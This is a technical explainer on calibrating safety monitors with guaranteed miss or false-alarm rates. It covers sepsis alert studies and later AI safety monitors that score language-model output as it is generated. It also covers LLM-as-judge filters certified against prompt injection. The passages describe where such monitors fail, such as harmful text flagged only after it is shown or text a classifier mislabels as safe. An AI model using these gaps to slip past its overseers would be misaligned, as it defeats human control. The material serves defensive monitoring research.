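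## Hospital alerts: when false alarms are limited too

An operator can dismiss a fire camera's false alarm by looking at a picture, but a false alarm on a hospital ward takes a nurse away from other patients. Suppose a monitor watches 1,000 patients, 20 of whom (2%) are in danger, and its threshold holds the miss rate to 5%. With a false alarm rate of 30%, it raises 19 true alerts and 294 false ones. The share of alerts that are true, called *precision* or positive predictive value, is 19 out of 313, or 6%. The threshold meets its target miss rate, but staff must check more than 15 stable patients for each one in danger. Hospitals therefore often want a minimum precision or a maximum number of alerts as well, and there may be no threshold that satisfies every limit.

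### The Epic Sepsis Model

Many hospitals use automatic alerts for sepsis, a reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. One of the most widely used systems is the Epic Sepsis Model, which computes a score for each patient every 15 minutes. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of them with sepsis. At a threshold of 6, the model raised an alert in 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Its precision was 12%.

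No threshold could have made the model perform well. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.63. If the scores of patients with and without sepsis followed normal distributions with equal spread, catching 95% of the sepsis cases would have meant alerts for almost 90% of the patients without sepsis.

Epic had reported areas under the ROC curve of 0.76 to 0.83. University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the difference to how each side defined sepsis. Epic had used billing records and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers left out scores that came after clinicians had acted. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes Epic's reply that a higher threshold "would be appropriate for attending physicians and nurses". A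 higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed even more cases. Some of the misses did no harm, since 60% of the missed patients still got antibiotics in time, as Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports.

These results no longer apply to many hospitals, because Epic released a second version in 2022 that hospitals can retrain on their own patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were running it, although more than 100 organisations still used the first version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. With every threshold set so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases, precision was 13% to 26% for the new version and 7% to 14% for the old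 one. The new version's area under the curve was 0.82 to 0.92.

The threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 in one health system and 37 in another, so a hospital cannot safely use a threshold set elsewhere. The researchers describe 60% as highly sensitive, although it misses 40% of cases. If the normal approximation also holds for the new version, limiting misses to 5% of cases would lower its precision to roughly 5% to 10%.

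A hospital that used Youden's J would get a result in between. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports that this method gave a threshold of 9 for the new version of the model at Mass General Brigham. At that threshold, the model missed 18% of cases, and it had a false alarm rate of 19% and a precision of 11%. Precision was only 7% under the definition of sepsis that US hospitals use for quality reporting.

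### When staff stop responding

Staff who receive mostly false alarms may begin to ignore them all, a problem known as *alarm fatigue*. For the patient, an ignored alert is no better than a missing one. If staff respond to a share r of the alerts, whether true or false, the miss rate in practice is

$$1-r\,(1-\text{miss rate}).$$

If the system misses 5% of patients in danger and staff respond to 70% of its alerts, about a third of those patients get no help from it.

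A higher threshold can therefore catch more patients in practice. With the two normal distributions from the earlier examples, and again 2% of patients in danger, a threshold that misses 5% of those patients has a false alarm rate of 36% and a precision of 5%. One that misses 20% has a false alarm rate of 12% and a precision of 12%. If staff respond to 95% of the alerts at the higher threshold, they reach 76% of the patients in danger. The lower threshold produces many more alerts, and staff would have to respond to more than 80% of them to reach more of these patients.

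It is less certain how quickly responses fall as precision drops. *Partial VOROS* (Ratigan, Heuton and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of critical care doctors in South Korea whose main worry about early warning systems was false alarms. The median doctor wanted a precision of at least 28.5%. The new Epic model did not reach that in any of the four health systems, even while missing 40% of cases. The survey recorded what doctors wanted, not how many alerts they ignored, so a hospital would have to measure that itself.

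Counting one alert per patient also understates the burden of false alarms. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran the new Epic model on 31,951 hospital stays without showing staff the scores. At a threshold of 25, there were six false alerts for each true one when they judged each stay by its highest relevant score. There were 24 false alerts for each true one when they judged the scores hour by hour, checking whether sepsis followed within eight hours.

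One way to limit false alarms is to mute a patient's alerts for several hours after the first one. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the area under the hourly ROC curve fell from 0.62 to 0.53, close to chance. They suggest that patients who later develop sepsis often set off an early false alarm, and the mute then silences the later, useful alert. A miss-rate guarantee calibrated on the scores alone would not cover misses caused by muting. The calibration has to include the muting rule, so that a patient counts as caught only if an audible alert came in time.

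### Three limits in one plot

Precision and workload depend on the two error rates and on how common the danger is, so limits on them can appear in the ROC plot. Let N be the number of patients and π the share in danger. TPR is again the detection rate and FPR the false alarm rate. The monitor then raises πN·TPR true alerts and (1−π)N·FPR false ones. For a minimum precision v, rearranging the definition of precision gives

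$$\text{TPR}\ \ge\ \frac{v}{1-v}\cdot\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\;\text{FPR}.$$

This is a line that rises from the bottom-left corner, and acceptable thresholds lie on or above it. If staff can handle at most K alerts, then

$$\text{TPR}\ \le\ \frac{K}{\pi N}-\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\;\text{FPR},$$

a line that falls steeply from left to right, with acceptable thresholds on or below it. The limit on misses is a horizontal line at height 1−ε. On a smooth ROC curve where precision falls steadily as the threshold falls, all three limits can hold only if the false alarm rate at that height is no more than the smaller of

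$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{1-v}{v}\cdot\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{K/N-\pi(1-\varepsilon)}{1-\pi}.$$

With 1,000 patients, 2% of them in danger, and a 5% limit on misses, a minimum precision of 25% allows a false alarm rate of up to 5.8%. A maximum of 100 alerts allows up to 8.3%. The monitor in the opening example has a false alarm rate of 30%, which exceeds both limits, and more calibration data would not change that. The table shows what each limit, taken alone, means for a monitor whose scores follow the two normal distributions.

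| Limit | Lowest possible miss rate | False alarm rate | Alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 5% missed | 5% | 36% | 373 | 5% |
| At most 100 alerts | 26% | 9% | 100 | 15% |
| Precision of at least 25% | 42% | 4% | 46 | 25% |

The two distributions would have to be about 3.2 standard deviations apart, instead of two, to satisfy all three requirements. That would raise the area under the ROC curve from 0.92 to about 0.99. A guarantee makes the conflict slightly worse. With 100 unsafe calibration cases, the high-probability rule from the mass-killing study would lower the average miss rate to 2%, but it would also lower the precision from 5% to less than 4%.

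If staff can handle fewer alerts than there are patients in danger, some of those patients will get no alert, even with a perfect score. If staff can handle 15 alerts and 20 patients are in danger, at least a quarter of those patients will get none.

Hospitals also need to check that the system stays within such limits once it is running. Ahmed (2025), in *Designing Safety Specifications for Clinical AI*, built automatic checks for models that predict how long patients will stay in hospital. The checks found cases where the predicted probabilities matched the observed frequencies well, but the number of alerts still exceeded the limit.

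### Partial VOROS

The precision and capacity lines enclose a *feasible region* of the ROC plot. Ratigan and colleagues use it to compare models when the hospital knows these two limits but has only a rough idea of how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. VOROS stands for "volume over the ROC surface", and "partial" means that only the feasible region counts. They put the costs of the two errors and the share of patients in danger into one number,

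$$t=\frac{(1-\pi)\,C_{FP}}{(1-\pi)\,C_{FP}+\pi\,C_{FN}},$$

so that the cost of a threshold is t·FPR + (1−t)(1−TPR). This is 0 for a perfect alert and 1 for one that gets every patient wrong. The calculation then has three steps:

1. For one value of t, find the model's cheapest threshold inside the feasible region.
2. Measure what share of the feasible region has a higher cost than that threshold.
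3. Repeat this over the range of costs the hospital considers plausible, and average the shares.

A higher average is better. A model that never raises an alert gets 0, and the best possible one gets 1.

Which warning score ranks best can depend on how many alerts staff can handle and how precise the hospital needs them to be. Ratigan and colleagues re-analysed the ROC curves of three hospital warning scores from 362,926 stays in Connecticut, where 4.6% of patients went to intensive care or died within 24 hours. The original study concluded that NEWS outperformed the other two scores. With partial VOROS, NEWS ranked first only when staff could respond to alerts for more than about 5% of cases. Below that, its successor NEWS2 ranked first if the hospital demanded high precision, and the Rothman Index ranked first if it accepted lower precision.

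The researchers tested whether the measure helps a hospital pick a model. Using intensive care records, they trained models to predict after 48 hours whether a patient would die during the rest of the stay. They used four measures to choose among more than 140 ROC curves, then calculated the weighted total of misses and false alarms on new patients. The lenient scenario required a precision of 15%, allowed alerts for half the patients and treated a miss as six to nine times as bad as a false alarm. The strict scenario required a precision of 50%, allowed alerts for a tenth of the patients and treated a miss as 20 to 40 times as bad.

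| Measure used to choose the model | MIMIC-IV, lenient | MIMIC-IV, strict | eICU, lenient | eICU, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOROS, ignoring the limits | 0.261 | 0.640 | 0.319 | 0.772 |
| Partial area under the curve | 0.303 | 0.538 | 0.336 | 0.707 |
| Highest detection rate within the limits | 0.302 | 0.538 | 0.336 | 0.707 |
| Partial VOROS | 0.261 | 0.538 | 0.319 | 0.707 |

(MIMIC-IV and eICU are the two collections of records. Lower costs are better.)

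No measure beat partial VOROS in any column, but at least one simpler measure matched it in each. The paper states that partial VOROS beat all three alternatives in the lenient MIMIC-IV scenario, but its figures show a tie with ordinary VOROS. The advantage of partial VOROS is that a hospital does not need to know beforehand whether the costs or the limits will matter more.

A precision limit can conflict strongly with a limit on misses. In the strict MIMIC-IV scenario, which allowed very few false alarms, the cost of 0.538 means that the chosen model missed roughly 70% of the patients who died.

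The limits also did not always hold on new patients. In the strict eICU scenario, the model chosen with partial VOROS met the limits on the data used to choose it but not on the test data. Ratigan and colleagues mention a precision of 44% where the minimum was 50%, and they advise setting limits slightly stricter than necessary. Tong, Feng and Li found the same problem with miss rates, but partial VOROS has no equivalent of their correction.

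### Guarantees for the people called safe or sick

Doctors often ask how far they can trust a particular result. Precision measures this for an alert, and the *negative predictive value*, the share of cleared patients who are safe, measures it for a patient without one. *Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents the safety-aware ROC (SA-ROC) method, which sets a minimum for each measure. The upper cutoff is the lowest score above which precision meets its minimum, and the lower cutoff is the highest score below which the negative predictive value meets its own. People review patients in the "gray zone" between the two cutoffs.

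Kim and colleagues applied it to two AI systems for mammograms, both cleared by the US regulator, on 1,000 images, of which 400 showed cancer. The first system had the larger area under the ROC curve, 0.928 against 0.882. But when the researchers required that no patient with cancer be cleared, the first system cleared only 167 people and the second cleared 290. The second system was therefore better for a clinic that wants to reduce its radiologists' workload without missing cancers, despite its smaller area.

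That comparison depends on very few images, because each system's cutoff lies at its lowest-scoring cancer. One unusual tumour could reverse the result, and Kim and colleagues warn that cutoffs are unstable at such strict settings. The "100%" was measured on images already seen and isn't guaranteed for new ones. But the lowest of 400 unsafe scores is also the threshold that the conformal and binomial rules use at rank 1. If new cancers are like the old ones, the system would clear at most 1 in 401 of them on average, and less than 0.75% with 95% probability. The method therefore has a guarantee on misses at this one setting, although the paper doesn't state it.

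*Conformal triage* adds a statistical guarantee to the same three-way division. Angelopoulos, Pomerantz and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Triage for Medical Imaging AI Deployment*, start with the strictest cutoff for the high-risk group and lower it step by step. At each step they compute a cautious upper bound on the share of wrong results in the group, and they stop before the bound exceeds the limit. They find the cutoff for the low-risk group in the same way. With high probability over the calibration data, both predictive values then meet their targets. (One formula in the paper limits the share of healthy patients called high-risk instead, but the procedure itself works with predictive values.)

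Conformal triage was tested on an AI model that detects bleeding and other serious abnormalities in head scans, with 3,000 scans used for calibration. A single ROC threshold with a negative predictive value of 95% produced 233 false positives, 45% of its alerts. Conformal triage produced only 8, or 5% of its alerts, but left 14% of the scans undecided. By these figures, true alerts also fell, from about 285 to about 150. Most of the patients whose true alerts were lost presumably moved to the undecided group, so the benefit depends on how soon a radiologist reads their scans.

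### Why the guarantee depends on how common the condition is

The guarantee for the low-risk group failed on a second set of 827 scans, which a senior specialist had labelled more carefully. The target negative predictive value was 95%, but the actual value was between 87% and 94%, depending on how the researchers turned the model's output into a score. Angelopoulos and colleagues attribute this to the calibration set having a larger share of scans labelled negative. When a larger share of patients is sick, a larger share of those cleared is sick too, even if the model works as before.

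The next table shows the size of this effect for an alert that always catches 80% of patients in danger and has a 5% false alarm rate.

| Share of patients in danger | Precision | Negative predictive value | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 91% | 88% | 20% |
| 10% | 64% | 97.7% | 20% |
| 2% | 25% | 99.6% | 20% |
| 0.5% | 7% | 99.9% | 20% |

The mammograms in Kim and colleagues' study correspond to the first row, and ordinary screening is closer to the last. A cutoff with 90% precision in the study could therefore give mostly false alarms in a screening clinic. The researchers simulated shares from 1% to 40% but say that simulation cannot replace tests on real populations. As the driving experiment showed, a limit on the miss rate does not have this weakness as long as the mix of dangerous cases stays the same.

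For rare conditions, a high negative predictive value is also easy to achieve. If 2% of patients are in danger, a monitor that never raises an alert has a value of 98%. In the study of the new Epic model, the values were 97% to 99% while the model missed 40% of the sepsis cases. If a monitor clears a share c of all patients, its miss rate is

$$\frac{c\,(1-\text{negative predictive value})}{\pi}.$$

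Suppose a monitor clears 90% of patients, 2% of all patients are in danger, and the negative predictive value is 99%. The monitor then misses 45% of the patients in danger. To keep misses at 5%, the predictive value would have to be about 99.9%, and proving that with 95% confidence takes about 2,700 cleared patients, none of them in danger. A hospital would have to follow a similar number of patients to find the 59 dangerous cases required by the binomial rule, so a guarantee on predictive value does not avoid the shortage of data.

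### Limiting misses or weighing costs

Clinicians have good reasons to want a firm limit on missed cases. A missed case of sepsis can be fatal, and hospital staff may never agree on how many wasted checks are as bad as a death. They can more easily agree that at most one case in 20 should be missed, and they can later check their records to see whether they stayed within that limit.

But every such limit implies a judgment about how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. For the two normal distributions with 2% of patients in danger, a 5% miss rate is the best choice only if one miss is as bad as about 180 false alarms. The economic estimates that Ratigan and colleagues use put the cost of a missed deterioration at 20 to 40 times that of a false alarm, and the threshold with the lowest total cost then misses 18% to 29% of the patients in danger. Another argument for weighing costs on the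 ROC curve instead is that false alarms also harm patients, because they take nurses away from other patients. An estimate in money may undervalue a life, though. With an extreme enough penalty for misses, the best policy may be to clear nobody, as Kim and colleagues found for one of the mammogram systems when they set the values so that missing a cancer was unacceptable.

The case for a strict limit on misses depends on whether the ward's staff can check every alert. If they can, the limit protects patients from a cost estimate that may be wrong. But if the limit produces more alerts than staff can check, some patients the monitor would have missed are still missed because nobody answers their alerts, and the hospital has to decide openly which patients to check first.

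A second check can ease the conflict. Wong and colleagues recommend adding one, such as a quick screening by the bedside nurse. Suppose that in the opening example a nurse dismisses 80% of the false alerts and wrongly dismisses 5% of the true ones. Doctors then see 18 true alerts and 59 false ones, and precision rises from 6% to 23%. But the overall miss rate rises to almost 10%. To keep it at 5%, the hospital would have to calibrate the monitor and the nurse's check together, with each missing about 2.5%.

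## Stopping a language model's output while it is being written

A language model writes its answer piece by piece, so a monitor can score each piece as it appears and stop the answer before the user has read all of it. Like the sepsis model that rescores patients every 15 minutes, the monitor checks one case many times, and every check is another chance of a false alarm. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) set the threshold so that the guarantee covers the whole answer.

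### One score for the whole answer

After each step, a second model called a *verifier* reads the text so far and estimates the probability that the output is safe. A step may be a fragment of a word, a line of reasoning or one reply in a conversation. The monitor raises an alert at the first step where this probability falls below the threshold. (Here the alert score is one minus that probability, so higher scores again mean more danger, and the alert comes at the first score that reaches the threshold.)

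Let $s_t$ be the alert score at step t and τ the threshold. Because τ is the same at every step, some step reaches it exactly when the highest-scoring step does:

$$s_t \ge \tau \text{ for some } t \iff \max_t s_t \ge \tau.$$

An answer whose steps score 0.1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2 therefore counts as a single case with a score of 0.7, which corresponds to the answer's lowest safety probability on the verifier's scale, 0.3. The threshold rules for robot grasps and mass killings then apply without change, with n as the number of unsafe answers in the calibration set. Only whole answers have to be exchangeable, so the rules still hold even though neighbouring steps tend to have similar scores.

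### Why a threshold for single steps fails

A threshold chosen from an ROC curve for single sentences has different false alarm and detection rates on whole answers. Suppose it raises an alert on 5% of harmless sentences and 80% of harmful ones, and that errors are independent across sentences. A harmless answer of ten sentences then has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40% chance of a false alarm, and an answer with seven harmless sentences and three harmful ones has a 99.4% chance of raising at least one alert.

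The false alarm rate also depends on the output's length. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates that a 5% rate per check becomes 23% over five independent checks and 64% over twenty. Real errors are rarely independent, and without assuming independence, the rate over ten checks could be anywhere from 5% to 50%.

A curve for single sentences can also understate how many harmful answers the monitor misses. Suppose half of all harmful answers contain nine blatantly harmful sentences each, and the monitor misses 2% of those sentences. The other half contain one subtly harmful sentence each, and the monitor misses 32% of those. The monitor then misses 5% of all harmful sentences but about 16% of harmful answers, because it catches almost every blatant answer and misses about a third of the subtle ones.

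A cautious way to limit false alarms is to divide the permitted false alarm rate by the number of steps. In *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Jing, Hsu and colleagues (2026) compared this with calibrating on the highest score in each sequence. Their detector checks each of an image generator's 18 steps for signs that it is reproducing a training image. With a 5% limit, dividing the rate requires at least 359 harmless sequences for calibration, while using the highest score requires 19. Dividing the rate produced false alarm rates of about 2%, compared with 4–5% for the highest score. Both methods detected more than 99% of the copies, but the highest-score method detected them earlier.

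*ConfGuard* (2026) is a monitor for language-model agents that plan machine maintenance. It missed its target on engine data when it was calibrated on separate time windows. Calibrating it over whole trajectories met the target but somewhat reduced detection.

### Two formulas for limiting misses

Let m(τ) be the number of unsafe calibration answers that get no alert at threshold τ. For an average guarantee, Schirmer and colleagues use conformal risk control, which chooses the largest τ with

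$$\frac{m(\tau)+1}{n+1}\le\varepsilon.$$

This gives the same threshold as the conformal rule for robot grasps. For a high-probability guarantee, they choose the largest τ with

$$U\big(m(\tau),\,n,\,\delta\big)\le\varepsilon,$$

where U is an *upper confidence bound*, a number that the true miss rate exceeds with probability at most δ. (In the paper, both formulas choose the smallest threshold, because its scores run the other way.)

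The confidence-bound version is stricter because it has to allow for an unlucky calibration set. It permits fewer misses among the same number of unsafe answers, and for a 5% limit at δ = 5% it needs at least 59 unsafe answers, the same minimum as the binomial rule. Collecting these takes longer when the model is more accurate. A model that gets 10% of its problems wrong has to attempt about 590 to produce 59 wrong answers, while one that gets 74% wrong needs about 80.

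### How the choice of bound decides what passes

There are many valid upper confidence bounds, and some are much looser than others. Schirmer and colleagues use the *Hoeffding–Bentkus* bound. When the observed miss rate m/n is below ε, a threshold passes if at least one of these two quantities is no more than δ:

$$e^{-n\,h(m/n,\,\varepsilon)}\qquad\text{or}\qquad e\cdot P(\text{Binomial}(n,\varepsilon)\le m),$$

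with $h(a,b)=a\log\frac{a}{b}+(1-a)\log\frac{1-a}{1-b}$. The second quantity is the exact binomial probability multiplied by e, about 2.7. The bound also works for partial misses, but a missed answer is all or nothing, so the exact binomial rule is also available and is slightly less strict.

The table compares the bounds for a 5% target, with δ set to 5% for all except the average guarantee. The false alarm rates again come from two normal distributions whose means are two standard deviations apart, this time of the highest score in each answer.

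| Rule | Fewest unsafe answers needed | Misses allowed among 1,000 | False alarms with 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average guarantee | 19 | 49 | 36% |
| Exact binomial | 59 | 38 | 41% |
| Hoeffding–Bentkus | 59 | 35 | 42% |
| Empirical Bernstein | 174 | 27 | 46% |
| Hoeffding | 600 | 11 | 60% |

An operator with 200 unsafe answers could get a 5% limit from every rule except Hoeffding's, which would force an alert on every answer.

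Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, measured this effect on real models. Kotte withheld outputs with low reliability scores, aiming to keep the error rate among the released outputs at or below a target with 90% confidence. This is closer to a hospital monitor's negative predictive value than to its miss rate. The study covered 716 combinations of model, data set, score and target error rate, with six open-weight models, tasks such as extracting names and answering questions, and targets of 20% or less.

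Hoeffding's bound certified 51 combinations. The *empirical Bernstein* bound, which is tighter when the observed errors vary little, certified 72. A betting method certified 80. It starts with one unit of money, bets that each calibration output will have an error below the target, and certifies a threshold if the money reaches 1/δ. If the true error rate is above the target, the bets lose on average, and the chance that the money ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ.

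None of the certified combinations exceeded its target on the test data in the main run. Hoeffding's bound alone would have missed 29 combinations that another valid method could certify. The differences were larger with little data. When Kotte used only a tenth of the data for calibration, Hoeffding's bound certified 1.1% of combinations and the betting method 4.2%.

No bound is best in every case. With a target of 30%, Hoeffding's bound certified 42 of 179 combinations, the betting method 41 and Bernstein's bound 35. Bernstein's formula includes an extra term that does not shrink when the errors vary more, and at loose targets this term outweighs the bound's advantage. Kotte notes that the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound is always at least as tight as Hoeffding's. Thresholds certified with Hoeffding–Bentkus exceeded their targets in 6 of 479 cases, well within the permitted 10%.

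A better bound cannot rescue a model that makes too many errors. If a share μ of all outputs is wrong and the target is α, Kotte shows that any system that meets the target must withhold at least

$$\frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

of its outputs. For a model that gets 24% wrong, a 10% target means withholding at least 15.6%. A limit on misses has no such minimum, because an alert on every answer always satisfies it.

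### Tests with a limit on false alarms

Schirmer and colleagues' main experiments limit the false alarm rate, not the miss rate. The same two formulas apply, but the calibration uses safe answers.

The first experiment used MATH, a set of mathematics problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of them and Mistral-7B solved 26%. Another model, o3-mini, compared each final answer with the correct solution, and a wrong answer counted as unsafe. The verifier was a *process reward model*, which estimates the probability that each step of a solution is correct.

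Both versions of the threshold kept false alarms within their limits over ten runs. The average version detected more wrong answers than the confidence-bound version, as expected from its less cautious threshold. Both raised the alert about halfway through the wrong answers they detected.

The other experiments tested how well the monitors detected harmful text. FineHarm, a data set from *From Judgment to Interference* (2025), contains single responses. The monitors detected nearly all the harmful ones using a verifier trained on FineHarm's own training data to judge unfinished text. Anthropic's red-teaming data contain conversations in which people tried to make a model misbehave, with ratings of how well they succeeded. On these data, the monitors used Llama Guard, a general safety classifier, as the verifier and detected less than 80% of the unsafe conversations. They still met their guarantee,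 because false alarms stayed within the set limits on both data sets.

Running a second model at every step takes a lot of computation, so Schirmer and colleagues tried a signal that the writing model already produces, the probability it assigns to each word fragment. They used the lowest probability in each step as the sign of danger. On Mistral's solutions, with a false alarm limit of about 30%, the share of wrong answers detected fell from over 90% with the process reward model to about 50% with this signal. The guarantee on false alarms was equally valid for both.

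### A rival that weighs the whole history

Schirmer and colleagues compared their monitor with the one that Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025) present in *E-valuator*. A single threshold ignores how the scores develop, so an answer that looks doubtful at every step may get no alert. E-valuator instead calculates, after each step,

$$M_t=\frac{p(\text{scores so far}\mid\text{failure})}{p(\text{scores so far}\mid\text{success})}.$$

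In a successful run, this ratio behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. Its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%, so an alert at 20 limits false alarms to 5% however long the run lasts.

In practice nobody knows the two probabilities, so E-valuator estimates their ratio with a separate classifier for each step, and estimation errors can break the guarantee. In Schirmer and colleagues' test with Mistral, this version exceeded its false alarm limits of 5% and 10%. A second version takes the highest ratio from each successful calibration run and applies the exact binomial rule to these values. It stayed within its limits and detected about as many wrong answers as the simple threshold with the confidence bound. It detected the most on the red-teaming data, while the simple thresholds detected the most on FineHarm.

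The two groups disagree about how useful the extra modelling is. Sadhuka and colleagues tested six data sets, and one of the methods they compared was almost identical to Schirmer and colleagues' design, using the binomial rule to set a threshold on the verifier's raw score. On the HotpotQA questions, with a 40% limit on false alarms, e-valuator caught 78% of failures and the raw threshold caught 36%. But the raw threshold's false alarm rate was 12%, far below the limit. The verifier probably wrote its probabilities as text, which would give many runs the same few scores. A threshold cannot separate tied runs, so this comparison may not be a good guide to verifiers with finer scores.

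The two groups also disagree about which monitors are faster. Sadhuka and colleagues found that e-valuator stopped failing runs on MATH after 5.5 steps on average at a 30% limit, while the other methods took at least 6.8. Schirmer and colleagues found that the simple thresholds were faster, but their measure of delay covers only the failures each monitor caught, so a monitor that catches more can look slower. For example, one monitor might catch 50 wrong answers halfway through, and another might catch the same 50 at the same point plus 40 harder ones at 90% of their length. The second would have an average delay of 68% instead of 50%, although it was never later on any answer. The simple thresholds' earlier alerts are more convincing evidence on FineHarm, where those thresholds caught nearly everything.

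### Tests with a limit on misses

The study limits the miss rate only in an appendix, where it tests only the mathematics problems. Both versions of the threshold kept the miss rate within the limit. Strict limits led to high false alarm rates, which were higher for Claude than for Mistral.

Schirmer and colleagues mention that Claude produces more correct answers. That alone cannot raise the false alarm rate, which is the share of correct answers that trigger an alarm. Claude's rarer mistakes may be harder to distinguish from correct answers. Claude also gives fewer wrong answers to calibrate on, which forces the confidence-bound version to set a lower threshold. The experiment covers only mathematics, so it doesn't show how many harmless conversations a monitor would interrupt to catch, say, 95% of harmful ones.

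The guarantee also does not cover timing. An alert on the last sentence of a dangerous recipe counts as a detection, even if the user has already read the rest. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* avoids this for robots by counting an alert only if it comes before the failure. A text monitor could do the same by calibrating on each unsafe answer's highest score before the harmful part begins. This would lower the threshold and require someone to mark where the harm starts.

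### Other guarantees on misses

A footnote in the May 2026 version of *E-valuator* describes a guarantee on misses, in which the user swaps the two hypotheses to limit the chance of failing to flag a failed run. Schirmer and colleagues nevertheless wrote in July 2026 that, to their knowledge, no existing monitoring tool for language models, including e-valuator, had such a guarantee. Sadhuka and colleagues did not report a test of the swapped procedure. It tests for evidence that a run is succeeding, so it would clear good runs early but could flag a bad one only by never clearing it, which makes it better suited to a final check than to stopping a run early.

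*CORA* (2026), a safeguard for agents that operate phones, came out in April but limits a different quantity, the share of all proposed actions that are harmful and carried out. If 2% of proposed actions are harmful, a 1% limit lets the agent carry out half of the harmful ones. If fewer than 1% are harmful, the agent could carry out all of them.

Kang, Chen and Li (2026), in *C-SafeGen*, describe a system that goes back and rewrites a passage when its safety classifier flags it. They prove a high-probability limit on the risk of the finished text, but the same classifier measures that risk, so harmful text that it labels safe is not counted.

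Two papers from November 2026 do give guarantees on misses. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) certifies a filter's rate of missed attacks. In *Learn then Bet*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove limits on misses and false alarms for agents that work through many steps. Their monitor learns simple rules and stops the run once they have fired often enough. A rule might flag an agent that repeats an earlier action and gets an error from a tool. The limit on misses depends on how well the rules separate failing runs from successful ones, whereas a calibrated threshold can meet its limit with any score by allowing more false alarms.

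Chen and colleagues tested the monitor on Ministral 3 8B, a small coding model, using software problems from SWE-bench Lite. The monitor cut the text the model processed by 34%, but it also stopped 13.6% of the runs that would have succeeded. Of the runs it let finish, 21.6% succeeded, compared with 18.3% of runs without the monitor. These figures imply that about 70% of the failing runs continued to the end.

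## Filtering attacks on language models: certifying one of many candidates

Some filters for language models give no score. An operator can place a general-purpose model in front of its chatbot and tell that model to answer every request with one word, BLOCK or ALLOW. The operator can then adjust only the *system prompt*, the instructions that the model receives before each request. A stricter wording usually catches more attacks but blocks more harmless requests. Each wording gives a single operating point, so the operator has no ROC curve along which to tune a threshold.

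In *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues choose such a prompt and limit its miss rate with high probability. Here an unsafe case is an attack, and a false alarm is a harmless request that the filter blocks. They point out that operators often cannot get a score, because Anthropic's interface for Claude does not return the probabilities behind an answer and OpenAI's reasoning models reject requests for them.

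Their main experiments concern *prompt injection*, where an attacker inserts instructions into text that a model will read, such as an email or a web page. David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that current language models do not enforce a security boundary between a developer's instructions and untrusted content. One defence is to filter text before it reaches the model.

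### Choosing first and certifying afterwards

The simplest way to combine ROC tuning with a guarantee works with or without a score. The operator picks an operating point on one sample, by whatever rule they like, and then counts its misses on another sample. The *Clopper–Pearson bound* turns that count into an upper limit on the true miss rate. If the filter misses m of n attacks, the limit U at confidence 1−δ is the solution of

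$$P(\text{Binomial}(n,U)\le m)=\delta.$$

If the true miss rate were above U, the chance of seeing so few misses would be less than δ. For a filter that misses none of 100 attacks, the equation becomes $(1-U)^{100}=\delta$, and the 90% limit is $1-0.1^{1/100}\approx 2.3\%$. With three misses, the limit is 6.6%. The mass-killing study uses the same binomial rule but solves for the threshold instead of the limit.

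The bound holds however the operator chose the candidate, as long as they did not use the certification sample to choose it. They may have weighed misses against false alarms on a ROC curve, capped the number of alerts, or tried out different wordings.

The drawback is that the limit may turn out higher than the operator hoped. When δ is 10%, a filter with a true miss rate of exactly 5% passes a 5% limit at most 10% of the time, so the operator has to tune for a lower miss rate. With 1,000 certification attacks, a filter passes if it misses no more than 40, and a filter with a true miss rate of 3% passes about 97% of the time.

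### The best of 20 candidates

If the chosen filter fails, trying others on the same certification sample raises the chance of certifying one that breaks the limit. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) notes that the theory of statistical inference assumes researchers fix their hypotheses before they gather the data. Suppose 20 filters all have true miss rates just above 5%. With 100 attacks and δ at 10%, a filter passes a 5% limit only if it misses at most one attack, and each filter has about a 4% chance of that. If their errors are independent, there is about a 53% chance that at least one of the 20 passes, so an operator who deploys whichever filter passes would break the limit far more often than the 10% that δ allows.

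The *Bonferroni correction* fixes this by dividing δ by the number of candidates. With 20 candidates and δ at 10%, each candidate's limit has at most a 0.5% chance of being wrong. The chance that any of the 20 limits is wrong is then at most 10%, even if the filters tend to miss the same attacks.

The correction raises the limit on the miss rate from 2.3% to 5.2% for a filter that misses none of 100 attacks. No candidate could then meet a 5% requirement, which would take at least 104 attacks, compared with 45 without the correction. But each further candidate raises the limit only slightly, and with 1,000 candidates it would be 8.8%.

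*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) builds a general method on such corrections. The method tests every candidate setting of a model and keeps those that pass. The guarantee covers all the kept settings at once, so the operator can pick the one with the fewest false alarms, even if they measure false alarms on the same data.

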